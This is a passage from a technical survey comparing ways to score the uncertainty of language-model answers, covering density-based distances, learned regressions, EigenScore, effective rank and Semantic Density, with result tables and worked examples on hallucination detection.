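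HUQ-MD looks much worse when Vashurin and colleagues group answers from all tasks by length. It has a lower PRR than sequence probability in all seven groups. Its PRR falls from 0.63 for answers of one or two characters to 0.40 for those of 7 to 24, and stays between −0.03 and 0.10 for answers of 25 characters or more.

Mixing tasks probably explains much of this drop. HUQ replaces scores with ranks, and if it ranks each answer against others from the same dataset, every dataset gets the same range of scores. A typical summary then looks no more uncertain than a typical translation, although the summaries in this benchmark are far worse. Sequence probability keeps a common scale across datasets, so it can still separate them. HUQ-MD also did badly on the summaries alone, with PRRs of −0.35 and −0.29 under AlignScore.

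### Learning the weights from graded answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues went further and trained a regression on distances from every layer. Their method starts with token-level distances averaged over each answer:

1. Split the graded training answers into two parts.
2. Use one part to fit the Gaussians for each layer, keeping only tokens from good answers.
3. For each answer in the other part, compute the average token distance at every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 32 numbers per answer.
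4. Reduce these numbers to 10 with principal component analysis, since distances at different layers may be highly correlated.
5. Train a linear regression to predict the negative of each answer's quality from the 10 components.
6. Refit the Gaussians on the whole training set.

The split matters because answers used to fit a Gaussian lie closer to it than new answers do. Training the regression on those same answers would use distances that are too small.

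With the sequence probability as an extra feature, the score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$U(y) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\, c_k(y) + w_P\, P(y \mid x)$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ are the components and the regression learns the intercept $b$ and the weights $w$. The weights can be negative, so the regression can reverse a distance that is lower for wrong answers. This is the check on direction that an unsupervised score lacks.

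Raw sequence probability is a poor feature for long answers. A 100-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a sequence probability of about 0.00003, and one with 0.95 per token has about 0.006. A linear regression treats these values as nearly the same, even though the language model was clearly more confident in the second answer.

Vazhentsev and colleagues found that, on most of the datasets, the method's PRRs were only slightly lower with 200 to 500 graded answers than with 2,000 to 5,000. The number of components also made little difference once there were more than five.

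### What do the distances add?

To see what density contributes, we can compare the sequence probability, the regression on relative distances, and the regression on both. The table gives PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with accuracy as the quality measure for MMLU and GSM8k and AlignScore for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Llama: probability | Llama: distances | Llama: both | Gemma: probability | Gemma: distances | Gemma: both |
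|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.772 | 0.450 | 0.790 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.475 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.588 | 0.607 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.537 | 0.769 |
| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.425 | 0.550 | 0.669 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.187 | 0.293 | 0.368 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | −0.071 | 0.479 | 0.528 |

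Adding distances to the sequence probability gains almost nothing on TriviaQA, CoQA and SciQ, which all have short answers. On TriviaQA, the improvement over the probability alone is less than 0.02 for either model. On CoQA and SciQ, the combined score is slightly worse than the probability alone.

On the datasets with longer answers, GSM8k and MedQUAD, however, the distances alone easily beat sequence probability on both models, and most of the combined score's performance comes from them. This is partly because sequence probability is a weak baseline for long answers. On MedQUAD, perplexity does better than sequence probability, with 0.438 for Llama and 0.321 for Gemma, but still does worse than the distances.

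The most striking result in the table is Llama's on MMLU, where two moderate scores, 0.405 and 0.504, combine into a much higher one, 0.816. On Gemma, the probability alone reaches 0.784 and the combination is slightly worse. The large gain on Llama may therefore come from something unusual about its probabilities on this task. For example, Llama may sometimes have answered in the wrong format. Such an answer would count as an error however probable it was, and would be easy to detect from hidden representations. Counting format errors separately from wrong choices would test this explanation.

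The regression can also do worse than either of its inputs alone. When it uses plain rather than relative distances, its PRR for Gemma on MMLU is 0.320, compared with 0.657 for the distances alone and 0.784 for the probability alone. For Llama on SciQ, the corresponding figures are 0.178, 0.385 and 0.582. A linear regression minimises squared error, so a few answers with extreme distances could distort the weights and worsen the ranking.

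Where the distances help, they may do so for reasons other than measuring unfamiliarity. The regression is trained on correctness labels, so it can use any patterns in the distances that correlate with errors, such as those reflecting an answer's length or topic. A regression trained on the same labels with only answer length and probability as features would show how much of the gain depends on hidden representations.

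### Moving to a new dataset

A user may have graded answers for some tasks but not for the one at hand. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this situation on Llama by training on 400 examples from each dataset except one and testing on the one left out. HUQ here combines sequence probability with the regression on relative distances. The last column shows SAPLMA, a small neural network that predicts correctness directly from a hidden representation.

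| Dataset left out (quality measure) | Sequence probability | Regression with probability | HUQ | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (ROUGE-L) | 0.452 | 0.207 | 0.413 | 0.241 |
| SAMSum (AlignScore) | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.229 | 0.075 |
| MedQUAD (ROUGE-L) | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.293 | 0.079 |
| MedQUAD (AlignScore) | 0.356 | 0.304 | 0.355 | 0.129 |
| TruthfulQA (AlignScore) | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.283 | 0.009 |
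| SciQ (AlignScore) | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.644 | 0.091 |
| MMLU (accuracy) | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.770 | −0.097 |

The regression scores lower than the sequence probability in three of the seven rows, and much lower on TruthfulQA. On MedQUAD, its PRR under AlignScore drops from 0.575 with MedQUAD training data to 0.304 without it.

HUQ does better, mainly because it stays close to the sequence probability. The two differ by less than 0.05 in the first five rows. HUQ is therefore the safer choice for a new task, since bad weights do it little harm, but density adds little in those rows. Its clear gains are on SciQ and MMLU.

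On MMLU, HUQ does better when trained on other datasets (0.770) than when trained on MMLU itself (0.609), which is odd because more relevant training data should normally help. The thresholds may therefore be quite sensitive to the data used to choose them, and it would be worth repeating the test on other models before relying on the 0.770.

### Checking single claims

A long answer can contain both true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer can't show which statements are true. Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored individual claims within long answers from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, using only the tokens that belong to each claim.

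The main competing method is Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), which is designed to ignore uncertainty that is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. At each token, CCP uses a separate language model to compare the meanings of the alternatives the model might have written. It then divides the probability of the alternatives that keep the claim's meaning by the probability of those that either keep or contradict it. The claim's score is one minus the product of these ratios over its tokens.

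Suppose that after "She was born in", the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "London" 0.2 and "a" 0.2, and writes "Paris". CCP leaves out "a" because it would begin a different kind of statement, such as "a small village". It keeps "London" in the denominator because "London" contradicts the claim. The ratio is therefore 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, compared with the plain probability of 0.6.

| Score | AUROC for detecting false claims |
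|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.489 |
| Probability of the claim | 0.620 |
| Regression on relative distances | 0.647 |
| CCP | 0.716 |
| Regression with CCP as a feature | 0.739 |
| HUQ with CCP | 0.750 |

In one test of one model, the distances alone are only slightly better than the plain probability of the claim, but combining them with CCP in HUQ improves on CCP alone by 0.034. That gain is small compared with the differences between models and languages. In Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark of generated biographies, the AUROC of CCP alone ranged from 0.61 for a Chinese model to 0.74 for an English one.

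### What the combination costs

The combined scores add little running time once they are trained. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured running times for Llama 3.1 8B across all their datasets. For the sampling methods, the model wrote five extra answers to each prompt.

| Method | Extra running time |
|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.04% |
| HUQ | 5.3% |
| Regression with probability | 7.6% |
| Sampling methods | 315–700% |

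These figures don't include memory use or setup work. Scoring every token at all 32 layers, with a reference and a background Gaussian at each, requires 64 covariance matrices. They take up about 4.3 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model itself at 16-bit precision. Someone also has to collect graded answers and repeat the fitting whenever the model changes. Sampling needs none of this preparation, so it may take less work overall for a system that handles few queries.

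### Training on hidden representations directly

Once graded answers are available, the distances may be unnecessary, because a classifier could learn directly from the hidden representations. The evidence on this is mixed. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, the regression with sequence probability ranked well ahead of SAPLMA, a classifier of this kind, on both models, but SAPLMA doesn't receive that probability. Without the probability, the regression on relative distances beat SAPLMA on six of the seven question-answering datasets above for Llama and on three for Gemma.

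Srey and colleagues found the opposite order in a later comparison on twelve datasets. The table shows average AUROCs. The last column is for their own detector, which combines hidden representations with the spread of each token's vectors across layers.

| Model | Sequence probability | Plain distances with probability | SAPLMA | Spread-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.795 |
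| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.653 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.809 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.674 | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.806 |

SAPLMA outperforms the distances on all four models, even though the distances were combined with the probability. The test somewhat disadvantages the distances, because Srey and colleagues used the plain version and most of their datasets had only about 800 graded answers for training, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for most datasets in the original study.

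The distances did best on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. With Llama 3.1 8B, their AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.810 for SAPLMA and 0.585 for sequence probability. This fits the earlier success on GSM8k, but the problems in this test were in English, Bengali, Japanese and Thai. If the model makes more mistakes in some of these languages, a score that only distinguished between the languages would still do well. Measuring the AUROC within each language would show whether this explains the result.

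Results on MMLU were much worse than in the original study. Srey and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before choosing an answer, and the distances with probability added had AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544. Most other methods were near chance too. Vazhentsev and colleagues had limited answers to three tokens, so their high PRRs on MMLU may not apply to models that write out their reasoning first.

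Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) also study how representations change between layers. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, they report that these changes separate correct from incorrect answers better than existing methods do on several question-answering datasets.

The best argument for distances or other compact features is that they seem to transfer better. When Srey and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another with Ministral 8B, a classifier using only hidden representations lost 22 points of AUROC on average and ended at 0.494, about chance. A classifier using only three numbers per token, the spread measurements and the entropy of the next-token distribution, lost 12 points and ended at 0.606. Within a single dataset, the two classifiers were about equally good, at 0.755 and 0.763. Vazhentsev and colleagues found the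 same pattern in their transfer test, where SAPLMA scored below the distance-based regression in six of seven comparisons. A hidden representation has thousands of entries, many of which may reflect the particular task, so a classifier trained on a few hundred examples can easily learn patterns that hold only for that task.

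## Is the spread of several sampled answers a better signal?

A density-based score compares an answer with reference texts. An alternative is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ. On short factual questions, this detects wrong answers better than Mahalanobis distance (MD), but it doesn't reliably beat sequence probability. It also can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

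Because every sample answers the same question, these methods need no reference set, and an unusual topic doesn't in itself make the score high.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measured the spread of the answers' hidden representations. Their EigenScore takes four steps:

1. Sample $K$ answers to the question. They used 10.
2. Record the vector of each answer's last token at the middle layer.
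3. Subtract from each vector the average of its own entries, and make the results the columns of a matrix $A$.
4. Compute the $K \times K$ matrix $\Sigma = A^T A$, whose entries show how similar each pair of answers is, and take the logarithm of its determinant.

With $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ for the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, the score is

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log(\lambda_k + \alpha)$$

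The constant $\alpha$ is 0.001. Without it, two identical answers would make the determinant zero and the score minus infinity.

Suppose three answers have vectors of length 1 after step 3. The similarity of two answers is then 1 if their vectors are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Three answers | Eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 3, 0, 0 | −4.24 |
| Two identical, one at right angles | 2, 1, 0 | −2.07 |
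| All at right angles | 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |
| Three paraphrases, similarity 0.95 | 2.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −1.63 |

The scores in the first three rows are as intended, but the last row shows a weakness. Three paraphrases of one answer score as more uncertain than two identical answers and a conflicting one, because the logarithm differs greatly between an eigenvalue that is exactly zero and one that is merely small. So EigenScore works best if the model repeats itself almost word for word when it can answer the question, or if its vectors depend very little on wording.

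Chen and colleagues justify the formula by its link to entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. A Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with covariance $C$ has an entropy of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det C$ plus a constant. EigenScore uses a $K \times K$ matrix instead of a $d \times d$ one, but a standard identity connects the two:

$$\det(AA^T + \alpha I_d) = \alpha^{\,d-K}\det(A^T A + \alpha I_K)$$

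Taking logarithms shows that the entropy of a Gaussian with covariance $AA^T + \alpha I_d$ is $\tfrac{K}{2}E$ plus a constant, so ranking questions by EigenScore is the same as ranking them by that entropy. EigenScore therefore measures the spread of a Gaussian whose covariance comes from the answers themselves, whereas MD measures how far one vector lies from the centre of a fixed Gaussian.

However, this Gaussian describes the spread of the answers around zero, not around their average, so three identical answers have an eigenvalue of 3. Whatever the answers have in common, including the topic, still affects the largest eigenvalue. The effect on the score is small, since doubling the shared part of ten nearly identical vectors adds only about 0.14.

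### Strong first results, weaker later ones

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the first LLaMA and on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT. The table gives AUROCs for the smaller LLaMA model. SQuAD contains questions about given passages. Word overlap is the normalised average number of words that the sampled answers share.

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
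|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore clearly outperforms the other scores on the two datasets that supply a text to read. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, it does no better than perplexity, which needs only one answer. Chen and colleagues found that vectors from the middle layers worked much better than those from the first or last layers, and that the last token's vector worked better than an average over all tokens.

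Later comparisons are less favourable to EigenScore. Vazhentsev and colleagues ranked 14 scores on Llama 3.1 8B, across 16 combinations of dataset and quality measure. EigenScore's mean rank was 10.44, worse than sequence probability (7.81) and perplexity (7.38). They used the middle layer, so a bad choice of layer can't explain this. But they sampled only five answers, and Chen and colleagues had found that performance improves up to about 15. Their datasets also include summaries and long medical answers, which can differ a lot in wording and all be correct.

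### Effective rank

Wang and colleagues replaced the determinant with the effective rank, a smooth count of how many directions the vectors occupy. They place the answers' vectors in a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of $m$ perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

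$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 1 for identical vectors and 3 for three vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. Multiplying every vector by the same number changes the EigenScore but leaves the effective rank unchanged. In the example above, the effective rank is 1.97 for two identical answers and a third whose vector is at right angles to theirs. It is 1.93 for the three paraphrases, which is lower, as it should be, but only by 0.04.

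Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of distinct meanings. This seems to overcount, since three paraphrases with a pairwise similarity of 0.95 have an effective rank of about two but express one meaning. Ten paraphrases with the same similarity have an effective rank of about 4.7. The effective rank can still be useful for ranking questions if paraphrases spread by about the same amount on every question.

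The tests covered three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, with ten answers sampled each time. Effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, but its average lead over EigenScore was only 0.002 to 0.006. Semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, was about as close to effective rank, so the choice among the three formulas made little difference in these tests.

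Both groups marked answers as right or wrong using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, though Chen and colleagues also used a second measure, which the table above uses. A correct answer can score low on ROUGE-L because it is a full sentence. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores about 0.29 and is marked wrong. A model that switches between single words and full sentences would then have both a wider spread and more correct answers marked wrong, which could make any spread-based score look better than it is.

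### Is one answer too little to go on?

Wang and colleagues also argue that measuring a single answer is not enough. They say that the randomness of generation builds up in the hidden representations as the model writes, and increasingly obscures the signs that the model lacks knowledge. With several answers, one can at least see how much the representations vary.

But sampling doesn't separate the two sources of variation either. Answers can vary because several are acceptable, as with the French rivers, or just because they are worded differently. The argument gives a reason to distrust some single-answer scores, but it doesn't show that a spread-based score measures only missing knowledge.

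The results also count against a strong version of the claim, because sequence probability needs only one answer and ranked above EigenScore. The trained classifiers in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* also needed only one answer. *D-Score* (2026) uses a single pass too, but without training a classifier. It treats a text's token vectors at one layer as a path and looks for hallucinations using the ratios between the path's singular values.

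### Semantic Density

EigenScore and effective rank give one number per question, so they can't say which of two sampled answers is better. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score each answer by how much support it has among the others. For an answer $y_*$ to a prompt $x$ and $M$ distinct sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the score is

$$\text{SD}(y_* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y_i \mid x)\, K(y_*, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y_i \mid x)}$$

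This is a kernel density estimate in which each sampled answer is weighted in proportion to its probability. The kernel $K$ is one minus the squared distance between two answers in an idealised space of meanings. It equals 1 if the answers are equivalent, ½ if they are unrelated and 0 if they contradict each other. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, determines which relation holds.

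This is a density over meanings, computed separately for each question. It doesn't use the model's hidden representations and, despite the name, has little in common with the densities in the earlier sections. A high value means confidence, so the uncertainty score is its negative.

Suppose a model gives these four answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Answer | Probability | Semantic Density |
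|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| It's Canberra | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| It became a federation in 1901 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Sequence probability gives "It's Canberra" and "Sydney" the same uncertainty, while Semantic Density scores "It's Canberra" higher because it adds up the support for Canberra across the sampled answers. But the irrelevant answer scores 0.6, twice as much as "Sydney". Any answer that neither agrees with the others nor contradicts them gets at least 0.5, so an evasive reply can appear fairly reliable.

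Qiu and Miikkulainen generate answers with a search procedure that favours probable but different ones. They weight each answer by the probability the model assigns it, so they don't need repeated samples to estimate how common it is. To avoid penalising long answers, they can replace this probability with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They tested seven models on four question-answering datasets and reported that their method, Semantic Density, did significantly better than six earlier methods. The models included Mixtral-8x22B, which is much larger than most models in this literature.

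### Spread and distance on the same data

In their hallucination study, Agnimo and colleagues tested both kinds of score on the same four tasks, so the results can be compared directly. They sampled ten answers per question and used the same ten for every method. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three models. "Distinct meanings" counts the groups of equivalent answers, and "contradiction" is the average probability that two samples contradict each other. Both use only the text of the samples and an entailment model.

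| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| EigenScore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Semantic Density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Distinct meanings | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Contradiction | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

All four spread-based scores beat MD on every task, although all four are below chance on RAGTruth. EigenScore does worse than sequence probability on every task, while Semantic Density does better on PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki.

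On the short factual questions of PreciseWikiQA, counting distinct meanings scores 0.73, while EigenScore scores 0.61 on the same samples, so using hidden representations didn't help there. Agnimo and colleagues say that EigenScore's vector is the decoder's hidden state for the last token, but they don't name the layer, so a late layer could be part of the problem.

Contradiction is the best of these scores on LongWiki, where the answers are a few hundred words long. Semantic Density may struggle with such texts because two long answers often make different claims but, as a whole, neither agree nor conflict. If the entailment model rated every pair as unrelated and all 11 answers (the ten samples and the one being scored) had equal weight, every answer would get a Semantic Density of about 0.55.

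RAGTruth is an awkward test for sampling because its annotated answers come from an existing collection, while the samples are new. EigenScore, the count of meanings and the contradiction score don't use the annotated answer, so they can only indicate whether the question tends to produce varied answers.

NonExistentRefusal shows another limit. The models usually answer a question about something that doesn't exist as if it did, so a correct refusal may differ from most of the samples. Semantic Density would then rate the refusal as uncertain, which may be why its AUROC there is below 0.5. Like an MD fitted to a reference set full of errors, Semantic Density measures agreement with what the model usually does.

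### The same wrong answer every time

A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every sample, so the uncertainty score is as low as for a fact the model has learned well.

Samples can all agree on a wrong answer even when the model isn't completely sure. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time, ten independent samples will all give that answer in about 35% of cases, and five will in about 59%.

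The spread also depends on the sampling temperature. A lower temperature makes the most probable tokens more probable. Suppose each answer is a single token, with a probability of 0.8 for "Sydney" and 0.2 for "Canberra". At a temperature of 1, the chance that all ten samples are "Sydney" is 11%. At 0.5, the setting Chen and colleagues used, the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.94 and the chance that all ten match it rises to 55%. Raising the temperature would produce more of the alternatives, but it also adds variation to answers that the model usually gets right. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore's performance dropped significantly at temperatures above 1.

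Repeated errors put a ceiling on the AUROC. Imagine the best case, in which all right answers have zero spread and every wrong answer has some spread, except for a share $c$ that the model repeats exactly. The repeated errors tie with the right answers, so

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{c}{2}$$

If the model repeats 40% of its errors across samples, even this ideal score can't achieve an AUROC above 0.8. In practice, correct answers vary in wording, which would make some of them look more uncertain than the repeated errors and lower the AUROC further.

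Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by clipping extreme values in the second-to-last layer, which they suspected of making the model overconfident. For each entry of the layer's vector, they clipped the highest and lowest 0.2% of values, using 3,000 recent tokens to set the limits. This raised AUROCs by at most 1.8 percentage points. The AUROCs were calculated over all questions together, so they don't show how many repeated errors the clipping exposed. Clipping would help only if it made the model less certain of its false answers than of its true ones.

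Wang and colleagues say such cases usually call for correcting the model itself, by editing its knowledge or fine-tuning it. *D-Score* defines a model-internal hallucination as an unsupported claim that the model internally rates as unlikely to be true. This definition excludes falsehoods the model has learned as facts.

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem, and it increases the running time. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, five extra answers already made the running time several times longer, and Chen and colleagues recommend 20. Sequence probability has the same problem, because an answer that appears in nearly every sample is also a probable one.

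A distance from reference texts doesn't depend on whether the model repeats itself, so in principle it could catch some errors that appear in every sample. Measuring the AUROC of MD on only the questions where all the samples agree would test this. MD would probably catch few of these errors, though, because a common misconception usually looks like an ordinary answer.
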